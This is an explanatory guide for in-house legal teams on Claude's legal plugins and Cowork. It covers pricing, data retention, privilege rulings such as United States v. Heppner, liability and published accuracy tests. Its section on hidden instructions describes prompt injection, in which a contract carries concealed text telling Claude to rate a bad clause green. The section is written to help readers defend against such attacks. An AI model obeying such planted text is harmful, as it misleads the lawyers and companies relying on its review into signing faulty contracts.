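The playbook deviation board is closest to the February contract review. The user attaches a playbook and some contracts, and Claude marks each clause as standard, fallback, deviation or missing. Anthropic's current product page, *Claude for legal teams*, says the board shows the contract's wording beside the company's position and sends exceptions to the right approver. The separate category for missing clauses is a useful change from the traffic-light colours, because a payroll contract with no data processing agreement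 needs a different response from one with a bad agreement, even though both problems are serious.

Another artifact, the tabular review, puts a set of contracts in one table, with a row for each contract. Northfield could use it to find which of its vendors' contracts cap liability below six months' fees. The other four artifacts check citations, compare the law in different places, track upcoming regulations, and display the team's open matters.

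Anthropic also advertises an artifact that acts as a single contact point for legal questions. The legal team adds its approved guidance and a list of who handles what. Claude answers routine questions from colleagues and sends the rest to a lawyer, and colleagues can track the status of those requests. The artifact does part of what `/respond` does, but colleagues can use it without going through the legal team first.

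The artifacts are easier to start with, but the deviation board still needs a playbook. As in February, a company has to decide on positions such as the lowest liability cap it will accept, if it hasn't already.

### Which version to install now

Anthropic still offers the general legal plugin, and its directory page describes the plugin with the February command names, including `/respond`, which the expanded version has replaced. Typing `/` in Claude shows which commands are available.

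New users are also likely to find the general plugin first because it is in Anthropic's Knowledge Work marketplace, which Claude includes by default. The practice-area plugins are in a separate Legal marketplace, which the user adds by opening Customize, then Plugins, and choosing "Add marketplace". The names and positions of these menus may vary because Anthropic has been merging Cowork with ordinary chat.

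The February plugin's work is now spread across several of the new ones.

| Function | General plugin, version 1.2.0 | Closest practice-area command |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting NDAs | `/triage-nda` | `/commercial-legal:review` |
| Reviewing contracts | `/review-contract` | `/commercial-legal:review` |
| Answering data subject requests | `/legal-response` | `/privacy-legal:dsar-response` |
| Issuing litigation holds | `/legal-response` | `/litigation-legal:legal-hold` |
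| Handling subpoenas | `/legal-response` | `/litigation-legal:subpoena-triage` |
| Checking a new product or feature | `/compliance-check` | `/product-legal:launch-review` |
| Finding a vendor's agreements | `/vendor-check` | None; the commercial plugin looks for earlier agreements during a review if a CLM system is connected |
| Daily briefing | `/brief` | None |
| Preparing for meetings | `/meeting-briefing` | `/litigation-legal:matter-briefing`, for legal disputes |

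The commercial plugin is the better choice for a team that mainly handles contracts, because its instructions fix several of the gaps in the February version. The general plugin still suits a small team that wants help with several kinds of legal work. To replace its contract, privacy and litigation functions, the team would need three plugins, each with its own setup interview, which would take 30 to 60 minutes in total. It would also lose the daily briefing.

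A team can install both, but they store the company's positions in different files. If someone changes the liability cap in `legal.local.md`, they would also have to change it in the commercial profile. Otherwise, Claude could accept a clause in one review and reject it in another.

### Plans and prices

Anthropic's US prices in November 2026, before tax, were as follows.

| Plan | Price per person per month | Minimum number of people | Usage |
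|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | 1 | Included, with limits |
| Max | $100 | 1 | 5 times Pro |
| Ultra | $200 | 1 | 10 times Pro's weekly limit |
| Team, standard seat | $25, or $20 with annual billing | 2 | 1.25 times Pro per session |
| Team, premium seat | $125, or $100 with annual billing | 2 | 6.25 times Pro per session |
| Enterprise | $20, with annual billing | 20 online, or 50 through Anthropic's sales staff | Charged separately |

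The Pro, Max and Team figures come from Anthropic's *What is the Pro plan?*, *What is the Max plan?* and *What is the Team plan?*. The Ultra and Enterprise prices come from the software company Runbear (2026), and the Enterprise minimums from Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?*. Anthropic's *Updates to Claude Team* (2026) announced the Team prices as a price cut two days before the plugin's release, and they have not changed since.

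Standard Team seats for five lawyers cost a total of $1,200 a year, billed annually. If one of them reviews long contracts all day and needs a premium seat, the total rises to $2,160. The premium seat also includes some use of Fable, Anthropic's strongest publicly available model family, while standard seats include the Opus models and smaller ones.

Pro has the same plugins for $20 a month, but Anthropic designed it for individuals. It lacks central administration, and users have to opt out if they don't want Anthropic to train models on their conversations. A company's only lawyer may prefer to share a Team plan with a colleague in another department, since two standard seats cost as little as $40 a month.

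The low price of an Enterprise seat covers only access to Claude. A five-person legal team buying the plan for itself would have to pay for 20 seats, or $4,800 a year, plus all of its usage. Enterprise makes more sense if the whole company already uses it, or if the team needs its additional security controls.

Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* describes another risk for companies that buy Enterprise online. They pay for usage in advance, and all users draw on the same balance. When it runs out, Claude stops working for everyone until somebody with billing rights adds money. Heavy use by the engineering department could therefore leave the legal team without Claude on the morning it needs to send a litigation hold. The company can reduce this risk by setting spending limits for individual users and, if it pays by card, turning on automatic top-ups.

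## What happens to confidential documents, and who answers for mistakes?

In the normal setup, Claude runs on Anthropic's servers, so reviewing a contract means sending its text to Anthropic. How long Anthropic keeps the text and whether it can train on it depend mainly on the customer's plan. If the review is wrong, the customer and its lawyers have to deal with the consequences.

### From the company's folder to Anthropic's servers

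Suppose Northfield's lawyer saves Tallow Payroll's draft contract in a folder and connects the folder to Cowork. Claude's file tools can then open everything in that folder, but nothing outside it. Anthropic says in its May deployment guide that Cowork doesn't index the rest of the drive in the background. It makes sense to create a folder just for the Tallow deal, because the main legal drive might also contain the file on Ms Claes's dismissal, which Claude doesn't need.

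In February, Cowork ran on the lawyer's own computer and stored the conversation there. Anthropic made cloud sessions the default in July, according to *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide from Harmonic Security, which sells AI security software. That default applies to Team customers, but cloud sessions are off by default for Enterprise customers, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*.

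In a cloud session, Claude works in a temporary workspace on Anthropic's servers and fetches local files through the desktop app. Anthropic destroys the workspace afterwards but saves the session and its files to the user's account, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. In a local session, the conversation history stays on the laptop, but the text Claude reads still goes to the model, so a local session doesn't keep a contract inside the company.

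Northfield should also check what it has promised Tallow. If their NDA lets Northfield share Tallow's price list only with employees, contractors and advisers, Anthropic may not qualify. A company that plans to use Claude regularly could add "service providers bound by confidentiality" to the permitted recipients in its standard NDA.

### What connectors can see

A connector signs in as the user, so Claude can see whatever that user can see in the connected program. In-house lawyers often have broad access. If Northfield's lawyer can open personnel investigations in SharePoint, a search for "Tallow" could bring up an investigation that mentions the vendor. Any documents Claude retrieves also pass through Anthropic's servers.

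By default, users on Team and Enterprise plans must approve a connector's write actions, such as sending a message, in each new task. Since 2 December 2026, an owner on an Enterprise plan has also been able to stop Claude from reading files and emails that carry chosen Microsoft labels, such as "Highly Confidential", according to Anthropic's *Block files and email by sensitivity label, now generally available*. The block applies to the Microsoft 365 connector and the Office add-ins. Anthropic calls it a best-effort filter and doesn't list connected local folders among the places it covers, so Claude may still be able to read a labelled contract if someone saves a copy there.

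### Training and retention

Team and Enterprise customers use Claude under Anthropic's commercial terms, while Pro, Max and Ultra are consumer plans, even when a company lawyer uses them.

| | Pro, Max and Ultra | Team | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Anthropic train on conversations? | Yes, unless the user opts out | Not by default | Not by default |
| Where do new Cowork tasks run? | In the cloud | In the cloud, unless an owner turns this off | On the user's computer, unless an owner turns on the cloud |
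| How long does Anthropic keep chats? | Up to 5 years if it uses them for training | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them, or for a period the company sets |
| What records of Cowork can the company collect? | None centrally | Activity events | Activity events and full transcripts |

The five-year figure comes from *Claude privacy*, a blog post by the privacy-software company Anonyome. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* says that removing a business customer's deleted chat from back-end storage takes 30 days.

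There are exceptions. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as a usage policy violation, the company can keep the text for up to two years, and its staff may read it. Anthropic also keeps data connected with user feedback for five years, so a lawyer who clicks thumbs-down on a poor contract review could preserve the material for much longer than intended. A legal team should probably tell its members not to use the thumbs-down button for confidential work.

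Zero data retention, under which Anthropic doesn't store prompts or answers after responding, isn't available for Cowork. Anthropic's May guide contradicts itself on this. It says that Enterprise customers can choose "zero-retention configurations" for Cowork, but also that zero data retention can't apply because Cowork has to store sessions to work. Anthropic's current documentation, *API and data retention*, excludes the Team and Enterprise interfaces from zero data retention, except for Claude Code on some Enterprise accounts.

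The shortest retention period an Enterprise customer can set is 30 days, and Anthropic keeps the data indefinitely if the customer sets no period. Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans* also says that opening an old chat restarts its 30 days. A chat in a project follows the project's retention period instead, which is indefinite by default. If the Tallow review is in a project, a 30-day limit on chats won't delete it.

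The rules for Cowork transcripts are less clear. Anthropic keeps its central records of local sessions for six years by default, unless the customer has set a different retention period. Its records of cloud sessions have no default end date. The retention settings cover chats, projects and artifacts, but Anthropic doesn't clearly state whether they cover a Cowork cloud session started outside a project. A company that has promised clients or regulators a deletion date should get a written answer from Anthropic on this.

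According to Harmonic Security, companies that can't accept any storage by Anthropic can use a version of Cowork that accesses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud and sends no conversation data to Anthropic. This version lacks the Compliance API, which Enterprise customers use to collect transcripts.

### Records of what Claude did

When the legal plugin was new, Cowork was a poor choice for any company that needed an audit trail. Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* (2026), a help page from March, warned that audit logs, the Compliance API and data exports left out Cowork activity. It said companies that needed audit trails should "not enable Cowork for regulated workloads". Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* repeated this warning and added that session data could stay on a laptop indefinitely, or be lost if somebody wiped the machine.

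Anthropic has since closed most of the gap for Enterprise customers. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* explains that these customers can now retrieve transcripts with the user's prompts, Claude's answers and the tools it used. The ordinary audit log still had no Cowork events in September, according to Harmonic Security. Even with those events, the log would be of limited use for reviewing legal work because it leaves out the content of chats. Harmonic Security advises turning on the Compliance API before anyone starts using Cowork, because the API's activity feed doesn't cover events from before it was turned on.

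Team customers get only a stream of events sent to their own monitoring software. The events include which files Claude read and whether a person approved each action, but Anthropic warns that they don't replace an audit log. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, the events always include folder paths, so a folder named "Claes dismissal claim" would appear in the security team's records.

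Keeping as few records as possible has become harder to justify in the United States. On 3 December 2026, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors in a memo to consider whether a company can reliably reconstruct from its records what its AI systems did and what people told them to do. The memo creates no new legal duty, but it specifically mentions zero data retention (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). Northfield could save each final review report with the signed contract, so that it has a record of why it accepted a clause even after the chat is gone.

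### Hidden instructions in a contract

Many of the documents a legal team reviews come from outsiders, and one of them could contain hidden instructions for Claude, an attack called prompt injection. For example, a contract might include an instruction to rate a bad clause green, in text that a human reader wouldn't notice.

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, an attack can succeed only if Claude reads untrusted content and is able to take a harmful action. But a contract review can go wrong even if Claude can only write a report, because one mistaken green rating may be enough to get a bad contract signed.

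Anthropic trains Claude to recognise malicious instructions and scans incoming content for them. In its automatic mode, Cowork also checks most actions before they run. In Anthropic's own tests, as reported by Harmonic Security, attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time against Claude Opus 5 without the extra safeguards and never with them. Anthropic still tells users that the risk isn't zero. An attack that only changes a rating may be harder to catch, because it involves no suspicious action to block. A lawyer can guard against it by reading the most important clauses in the contract itself.

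Some of Anthropic's safety advice is hard for a legal team to follow. Anthropic recommends keeping sensitive files away from Cowork, but the plugin's main purpose is reviewing contracts, which are sensitive. Anthropic also advises against scheduled tasks that use sensitive data. The plugin's daily briefing reads the lawyer's email, which can include messages from anyone, so running it by hand each morning would be safer than scheduling it and would take the lawyer only a few seconds.

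### United States v. Heppner

Attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to disclose, even to a court, confidential communications with a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The separate work product doctrine protects material that lawyers, their agents and, in some courts, the parties themselves prepare for litigation.

The Tallow contract isn't privileged, because Tallow wrote it and has a copy. But a memo from Northfield's lawyer explaining why the company could accept a six-month liability cap is probably privileged. If the two companies went to court, Tallow would want to read that memo and any conversation in which Claude helped write it.

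The first major ruling on this question involved Claude. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, learned that he was the target of a criminal investigation. He used Claude to write reports on his possible defence, then shared them with his lawyers. The FBI seized about 31 of these documents when it searched his home. According to Herrick's *Navigating Litigation Privilege Risk in the Age of AI* (2026), Heppner had used the consumer version of Claude.

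The federal judge in New York, Jed Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, held that neither rule protected the documents. He gave three reasons for rejecting attorney-client privilege:

- Claude isn't a lawyer, so these weren't communications between a client and a lawyer.
- The conversations weren't confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and to disclose data to third parties, including regulators.
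- Heppner wasn't seeking legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving it. When the government asked Claude whether it could, it replied that it wasn't a lawyer.

Rakoff thought the last point was a closer call than the others. If Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it "might arguably" have counted as their agent, much like an outside expert helping a lawyer. But the lawyers conceded that he had acted on his own. The work product claim failed for that reason, and because the documents didn't reflect the lawyers' strategy when he created them.

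A footnote in the ruling may matter more to companies. Heppner's lawyers said he had given Claude information that came from them. Rakoff wrote that even if the information had been privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. An employee who pastes the legal department's advice into a personal Claude account could give up privilege in the same way.

In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) call the ruling flawed and suggest that, under its reasoning, a defendant could lose privilege just for using an AI translator. Others have compared Claude to a cloud-based word processor. Rakoff answered that using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged either. That is true, but it doesn't explain why using one shouldn't destroy existing privilege.

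### Other courts

On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision, a magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, ruling that the work product doctrine protected material that a party without a lawyer had produced with ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Using Claude for Legal Work* lists similar rulings from Colorado, Texas and a New York state court.

Mintz's *Three courts no consensus* (2026) says three of the federal decisions reached "markedly different conclusions", while Herrick considers *Heppner* and *Warner* easy to distinguish. Herrick has the better argument, because Heppner had lawyers and bypassed them, while the Michigan plaintiff in *Warner* had none, and the federal work-product rule for civil cases covers material that a party prepares for itself. Also, sharing a privileged conversation with almost any outsider can end the privilege, but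 work product usually loses its protection only if it reaches an opponent or is likely to.

Courts have also restricted how parties to a lawsuit use documents they receive from the other side. In the Colorado case, *Morgan v. V2X*, the parties could put confidential material only into AI tools whose providers had agreed by contract not to train on it (Smith, 2026, *Morgan v. V2X Decision Marks Signals a Turning Point*). The order also addressed the provider's duty to delete the data.

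*Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports a 2 December 2026 ruling against Alan Tillman, whom Airbnb had sued over trademarks. A court order required Tillman to certify certain safeguards in writing before submitting Airbnb's confidential files to an AI tool. He gave OpenAI's Codex program access to a folder of those files, and the judge rejected his argument that he hadn't uploaded anything because they were still on his own drive. Connecting a folder to Cowork is very similar, so an in-house team should store documents under a court order separately and read the order before giving Claude access to them.

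### What the rulings mean for in-house lawyers

An in-house lawyer who uses the plugin on a Team or Enterprise plan is in a much stronger position than Heppner. Anthropic doesn't train on the conversations by default and is contractually bound to keep them confidential, and a lawyer is directing the work. Anthropic argues that this is enough to preserve privilege if the lawyer's company also follows good practices. Anthropic obviously benefits from that conclusion, and it acknowledges that none of the rulings comes from an appeals court. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists lawyers' own use of AI and the use of non-public tools among the questions that *Heppner* left open.

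The claim to privilege is weaker for other employees. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* argues that a business plan solves only the confidentiality problem. If a sales manager asks Claude whether Northfield can get out of a contract, the manager still isn't talking to a lawyer. The same applies to a manager who runs the NDA triage and signs an NDA rated green without consulting counsel.

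The law firm Epstein Becker Green advises companies to make lawyers' oversight clear and send legal questions to lawyers instead of chatbots. If colleagues do use the plugin, the legal department could instruct them in writing to use it for a specific purpose and report the results to a named lawyer. That would fit Rakoff's comment about counsel's direction, although no court has approved such an arrangement for this plugin.

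Work product protection will rarely apply to the plugin's everyday output, because Northfield doesn't expect a lawsuit when it buys payroll software. For most contract reviews, the company would have to rely on attorney-client privilege, which covers legal advice but not ordinary business advice. A report that mixes liability terms with comments on price may be only partly protected.

### Who is responsible for a mistake

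Anthropic states in the README that the plugin "assists with legal workflows but does not provide legal advice". If Claude recommends accepting a clause, the recommendation becomes a lawyer's advice once a lawyer checks it and passes it on. A company that acts on an unchecked recommendation is acting without legal advice. The disclaimer could also hurt a non-lawyer's privilege claim, since Rakoff used a similar statement from Claude against Heppner.

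American lawyers have the same professional duties whether or not they use AI. The main national guidance is Formal Opinion 512 (2024) from the American Bar Association. Anthropic's privilege guidance summarises it as applying the existing duties of competence, confidentiality, supervision and verification, and lists later opinions from Florida, Texas, New York City and elsewhere that take the same approach. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets and enforces its own rules.

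A lawyer who uses the plugin competently understands what Claude can get wrong and checks its work accordingly. If Claude reports that a contract has no cap on liability, the lawyer should read the liability clause.

Confidentiality depends partly on which Claude plan the lawyer uses. Nutter McClennen & Fish's *After Heppner* warns that lawyers who put client information into consumer AI tools run an ethical risk, apart from any loss of privilege. For an in-house lawyer, the client is the company. A lawyer with a Pro account works under consumer terms even after opting out of training.

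Supervision covers the people who use the plugin as well as its output. A senior lawyer who writes the NDA criteria and lets colleagues sign any NDA marked green is responsible for making that system sensible. This could include rereading a sample of the green NDAs each month and stopping the arrangement if Claude has missed something.

If Claude overlooked Tallow's three-month liability cap and Northfield signed, the cap would still be binding, and the tax error in the earlier example would leave Northfield with a $110,000 loss. Northfield would be unlikely to recover that from Anthropic on the basis of the plugin, because the open-source licence provides the files "as is" and excludes liability as far as the law allows. Anthropic also tells Cowork users that they remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf. If an outside law firm had missed the cap, Northfield could have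 considered a negligence claim, and the firm would probably have had insurance to cover it.

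## How well does it work?

No controlled test of the plugin appears to have been published, so nobody can say how often Claude would miss a clause like Tallow's three-month liability cap. Researchers and software companies have instead tested Cowork with a playbook, Claude models on their own, and rival legal products, some of which use Claude. These results are only a rough guide to the plugin. A Claude model may answer legal questions well but skip a clause when comparing a long contract with dozens of playbook positions, and a commercial product may run checks that the plugin lacks.

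*There's No Free Benchmark*, a paper on Stanford Law School's website, argues that little information exists about how well other widely marketed legal AI products perform.

### Tests of the plugin and of Cowork

The most detailed hands-on test of the plugin comes from Wagner, whose company, The Contract Network (TCN), sells competing software. In February 2026, TCN ran the plugin and its own software on an NDA for the sale of a company and on a clinical trial agreement, then counted the substantive changes each one made.

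| Document | Claude's instructions | Changes by Claude | Changes by TCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDA for a company sale | The plugin's built-in ones | About 6 | Over 50 |
| The same NDA | TCN's playbook | About 30 | About 45 |
| Clinical trial agreement | TCN's playbook | 11 | 163 |

The first two rows are good evidence for writing a playbook, since Claude made about five times as many changes to the same NDA once it had one. But the number of changes is a poor measure of quality. Making 163 changes to a contract may protect the company well, or it may annoy the other side. No outside lawyer graded the results. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted each judgement about which version was better, and TCN's staff reviewed it.

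The specific omissions are more useful than the totals. In the clinical trial agreement, Claude made no changes to the section on patients' health information, although the playbook called for two. In the NDA, using only the built-in instructions, it left intact a three-year ban on hiring the seller's staff, although Anthropic's own triage rules treat a ban on recruiting staff as a red fault. TCN's comparison shows a comment beside that clause, but the comment is about exceptions to confidentiality.

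*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) came closer to a controlled test. All three researchers work for Fujitsu's research arm in India and were promoting their own method of contract review. They put 40 rules from a real company's NDA playbook into `legal.local.md`, the plugin's settings file, and had Claude check four real NDAs against them in Cowork. The company's own reviewers had produced or verified the correct answers. However, the researchers wrote their own prompt and output format and don't mention installing the plugin.

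Claude Opus 4.6 got 85% of the 160 decisions right, and the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 got about 76%. The published scores imply that Opus found 27 real departures from the playbook and made 24 mistakes, either missed departures or false alarms. Most of the rules raised no problem, so a tool that approved everything would have scored between 68% and 83%. Opus was only somewhat better than no review at all on this measure, although approving everything would have found none of the 27 departures.

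Both Claude models are now several versions old. Newer ones would probably do better, but nobody has published a repeat of the test.

Other hands-on accounts are less detailed. In *A (Retired) Lawyer’s Take on Claude’s Legal Plugin*, Sparks (2026), who practiced law for 30 years, thinks Claude is surprisingly good at flagging problems in routine contracts, but he doesn't name any documents or count errors. In *Testing Cowork for Legal Review*, Taiar used a different skill to extract dates and other details from a small set of legal documents. Claude produced a spreadsheet with a page number and quotation for every answer, which would make the answers easy to check, but Taiar doesn't give an error rate.

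### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic says its own legal team has saved a lot of time with Claude.

| Work | Before | After | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing marketing material | 2–3 days | 24 hours | A shared Claude project with the lawyers' past guidance |
| Writing a privacy impact assessment | About 2 hours | 30 minutes | Claude connected to a folder of earlier assessments |
| Redlining a contract | Hours | Minutes | Claude in Google Docs and Microsoft 365, with the company's playbook |

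None of these setups is the February plugin, although the redlining one does similar work. Anthropic doesn't say how many documents it timed or how many mistakes the lawyers found.

The marketing figure is turnaround time, which can include hours when a request is waiting in a queue. The 24 hours probably leaves out the time marketing staff now spend checking their drafts with Claude before submitting them. The privacy figure covers the whole process, so it is a better measure of effort. But Mark Pike, the Anthropic lawyer, gave different numbers in Legal Business' *‘I absolutely rely on Claude’*, saying an assessment had gone from two or three hours to 20 minutes. Both sets of figures look like estimates rather than careful measurements.

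Lawyers use Cowork a lot. Pike told Artificial Lawyer that legal had become Cowork's leading "power-user job function", with over three times the usage of any other. In its May announcement, Anthropic more cautiously called legal professionals the most engaged Cowork users of any "knowledge-work function". Neither source explains how Anthropic measured this, and both claims cover all use of Cowork, not just the plugin.

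Heavy use is some evidence that lawyers find Claude worth their time, but it doesn't show that the answers are right. Contracts are long, so each review uses a lot of computing, and rerunning a poor review uses more. If Claude misses a fault in a contract, the person who signs it may not find out for years, and would have no reason to stop using Claude in the meantime.

### Comparisons with lawyers and rival products

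*Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024) concluded that AI models could identify legal issues in contracts about as well as junior lawyers. In April 2026, Ivo, which sells contract review software, compared its product with Claude for Word (one of Anthropic's legal tools) and with a lawyer from a large American firm. All three reviewed the same 19 real contracts, including NDAs, and three experienced lawyers graded the results without knowing who had produced them.

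| Reviewer | Score out of 10 | Time per contract |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 4.56 | About 32 minutes |
| Ivo | 4.52 | 2 minutes 45 seconds |
| Claude for Word, with Opus 4.6 | 3.50 | 4 minutes 53 seconds |

Claude scored about three-quarters as high as the lawyer and took less than a sixth of the time. The lawyer's score was also low, so human review doesn't necessarily catch everything. But the test included only one lawyer, and the graders also scored formatting and comments, which matter less than finding a dangerous clause. The test also used Claude for Word, not the plugin, and Claude received the playbook as a prompt instead of through a settings file.

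Ivo describes the study as independent, but Ivo published the results, and its product outperformed Claude. TCN and Fujitsu's researchers also found that their own systems did better than Claude. GC AI's *In-House Legal Bench*, which used answer keys written by lawyers, likewise found that GC AI's product did better. Companies rarely publish tests they lose, so these results may be a biased sample.

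*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built by Thomson Reuters, which competes with Anthropic in legal software. On contract understanding, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 77.2%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.4%, the Thomson Reuters model scored 71.0% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 69.6%. These differences are small enough that a good playbook may matter more than the choice of model.

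### Tests of the underlying models

The best-known legal score for a Claude model is Opus 4.7's 90.9% on BigLaw Bench, a test owned by Harvey, a legal AI company that offers Claude models to its customers. Blockchain News reports that Claude Fable 5 later scored 93.4%. Tokmakov (2026), in *Claude for Legal Review*, points out that the test is internal to Harvey, which is both a partner and a competitor of Anthropic. BigLaw Bench also covers many kinds of legal work, so a score of 90.9% doesn't mean that Claude reviews nine out of ten contracts correctly.

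Claude scores far lower on Harvey's other main test, the Legal Agent Benchmark. The model gets a whole legal assignment, such as reviewing a set of documents and writing a memo, and passes only if its work meets every requirement on a list that experts prepared.

| Model | Assignments passed | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Harvey |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | Harvey |
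| Claude Fable 5 | 13.3% | Harvey (2026) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | Vals AI (2026) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | Artificial Analysis |
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | Artificial Analysis |

Vals AI and Artificial Analysis are separate testing companies that used different versions of the benchmark, so the table doesn't show that Fable 5.2 is worse than Fable 5.

A model can do most of an assignment well and still fail. If an assignment has 40 requirements and the model has an independent 95% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all 40 only about 13% of the time. By the same arithmetic, if Claude got each part of the plugin's ten-part NDA checklist right 98% of the time, about 82% of its reports would be entirely correct.

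*Parthenon Law* (Geng and Liu, 2026) reports this pattern in 12,510 attempts at Harvey's assignments. The best ordinary setup met about 83% of the individual requirements but completed barely one assignment in eight. Adding Geng and Liu's own library of legal procedures and automatic checks raised the share of requirements met to about 90%. They attribute the gain to procedures with built-in checks, not to longer instructions. This matters for the plugin, which has written procedures but no code to check the results. Nobody seems to have compared Claude with and without the plugin, so it isn't clear how much the plugin's instructions improve accuracy.

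Contract review is still difficult for Claude and other models. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 could list the risks in a clause from the other side of a deal, suggest negotiating points and rewrite the clause. The clauses came from Japanese model contracts, and each had a checklist of three to six items based on official commentary. Opus covered 47.5% of the items, while the free-to-download models in the test covered 17% to 27%. One version of the paper's own model, which specialises in Japanese law, covered 24% of the items but scored 82.9% on a separate drafting test.

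Opus 5.5 also graded the reviews, which is a weakness of the test. Useful points that weren't on the checklist earned no credit, so a score of 47.5% doesn't mean that Claude missed half the serious faults. The Japanese-law model did better at drafting, which makes sense because someone drafting a contract has a list of what to include, while a reviewer has to work out what is wrong.

### Which errors matter most

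The most dangerous error is rating a faulty NDA green, and missing clauses are a particular concern. LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026) reports that general AI models often accepted an NDA that didn't define why the parties were sharing information, apparently because every NDA implies some purpose. Claude could miss the absence of an independent-development carveout in the same way. LegalOn sells a competing product and used an AI model as the judge, so its description of the errors is more useful than its ranking.

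Models also have trouble finding terms that conflict with what the reader expects. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026) tested ten free-to-download models on ContractNLI, a collection of NDAs paired with statements about what they say. The best model found only 56% of the statements that an NDA contradicted, while several found more than 80% of those it supported. None of the ten was a Claude model, and most were much smaller, but the same weakness is worth watching for in Claude.

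Claude can also find the right clause but give it the wrong rating. LegalOn found that models sometimes identified a time limit without checking the number, or approved a clause that met only one of two requirements. For example, Northfield's playbook might require Tallow to report data breaches within 72 hours and delete the data when the contract ends. If the contract includes only the breach-reporting requirement, Claude might still mark the data protection terms green.

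False alarms do less harm, but too many use up the time the plugin was supposed to save. Malik and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, a simple prompt with each playbook rule. Between half and more than four-fifths of the model's warnings were wrong, depending on the NDA.

Invented wording is usually easier to catch than problems in a redline, because a lawyer can search the contract for any clause Claude quotes. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) tests 22 types of clause for legal failures that fluent writing can hide. In *ContractScrub*, experienced lawyers wrote contracts with errors such as wrong cross-references and misused defined terms, and only one leading model found more than 60% of them on average. If Tallow's contract defines "Subscription Fees" and Claude's redline caps liability at twelve months of "Service Fees", the two companies could later disagree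 about the amount. The lawyer should read each redline in the full contract, not just in Claude's report.

Claude may also make mistakes about the law, especially in a compliance check that relies on its general knowledge. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) tested AI models on 413 questions about American law. The share of completely correct answers fell by an average of 22.5 percentage points when the models had no research tools.

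Finally, the same question can get different answers on different runs. In the GPT-4.1 test, the model got about 76% of decisions right in a single run, but only 69% right in all ten runs. Adding a more explicit version of each rule raised the single-run figure to 84%. A company could do the same in its playbook, for example by replacing "reasonable survival period" with "survival of five years or less".

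### What a 5% miss rate means

Suppose a company receives 1,000 NDAs a year and 40 have a serious fault. If Claude misses 5% of those 40, it will rate two faulty NDAs green.

| Miss rate | Expected number missed, out of 40 | Chance of missing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 | 33% |
| 5% | 2 | 87% |
| 20% | 8 | Over 99.9% |

The last column assumes that the misses are independent. But ten of the faulty NDAs might use the same vendor's form, and Claude could miss the fault in all ten.

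A 5% miss rate is also different from 95% accuracy. A tool that rated every NDA green would rate 960 of the 1,000 correctly, or 96%, but miss every serious fault. An accuracy figure for NDA review should therefore come with the number of faulty NDAs in the test and the number of those the tool found.

Now suppose Claude also flags 10% of the 960 sound NDAs by mistake. Lawyers would have to look at 134 NDAs, 38 faulty and 96 sound. The other 866 would be marked green, including the two faulty ones Claude missed. If a lawyer reread 50 of these at random, the chance of finding at least one of the two would be about 11%. Random checks are good for finding mistakes Claude makes often, but they rarely catch occasional ones.

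Reading all 866 green NDAs for five minutes each would take a lawyer 72 hours, or 36 hours for each missed fault, assuming the lawyer found both. That could be worthwhile if a single bad NDA might lose the company an acquisition or an important product. For most companies, a word search would be a quicker first step. The legal team could search the NDAs for terms such as "solicit", "exclusive" and "perpetual", and list any that don't contain "independently developed". The search would miss faults worded differently, but it wouldn't depend on Claude's reading of the document.

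### A trial on the company's own contracts

A company can estimate the plugin's miss rate by testing it on NDAs the company has already signed. Most of these will have few serious faults left because lawyers removed them before signing, so the team has to put some back in.

1. One lawyer copies 100 signed NDAs and adds a serious fault to 60 of them. The lawyer might delete a carveout, change a three-year term to ten years, or hide a hiring ban under "General Provisions". The lawyer keeps a list of the changes somewhere Claude can't read it.
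2. A second lawyer, who hasn't seen the list, reviews 20 of the NDAs and records the time. This shows how many faults a person would miss, and may reveal some real ones that the first lawyer overlooked.
3. A colleague runs `/triage-nda` on all 100, using the company's normal playbook and starting a new task for each NDA. The colleague then repeats 20 of them twice more.
4. The team compares the reports with the list. It counts the faults Claude missed, the sound NDAs it flagged, the quotations that don't match the document, and the NDAs whose colour changed between runs.
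5. A lawyer records how long it takes to check Claude's reports, so that the team can compare the total with an ordinary review.

For each added fault, the team should check the explanation as well as the colour. Claude might rate an NDA red because of its governing law without flagging the hiring ban. That counts as a miss, because a lawyer who fixed only the reported problem would still sign an NDA containing the ban.

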